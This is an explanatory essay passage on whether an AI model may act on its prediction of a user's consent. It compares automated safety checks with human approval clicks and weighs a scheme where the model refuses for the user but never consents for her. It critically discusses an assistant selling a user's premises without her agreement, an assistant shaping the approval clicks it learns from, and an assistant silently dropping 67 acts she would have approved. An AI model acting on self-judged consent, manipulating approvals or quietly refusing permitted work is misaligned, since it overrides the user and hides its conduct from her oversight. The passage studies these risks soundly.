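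An automated check can stop more dangerous actions than a tired person can. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. But the check screened for danger, and a safe act can still be unauthorized. A sale of Ana's premises at a fair price to an honest buyer might pass every safety check even though she never agreed to it. If the assistant instead sells because it predicts that she would agree, it is relying on hypothetical consent again and judging for itself what she wants.

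The approval data also make prediction look easier than it is. If users approve 97% of requests, a model that always predicts yes will match their answers 97% of the time, but it will also approve every dangerous command. Training on such records would teach the assistant how Ana clicks when she is tired, and if the assistant had influenced her clicks, it would be learning from the effects of its own behavior.

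Norval and Henderson mention the safer option of asking the person whenever the model predicts that she would agree. The model could then refuse on Ana's behalf but never consent for her. In the 200-request example, she would answer 36 requests and could stop the three she didn't want. But the assistant would drop 67 acts that she would have approved, and she would never know about them unless it kept a list she could check.
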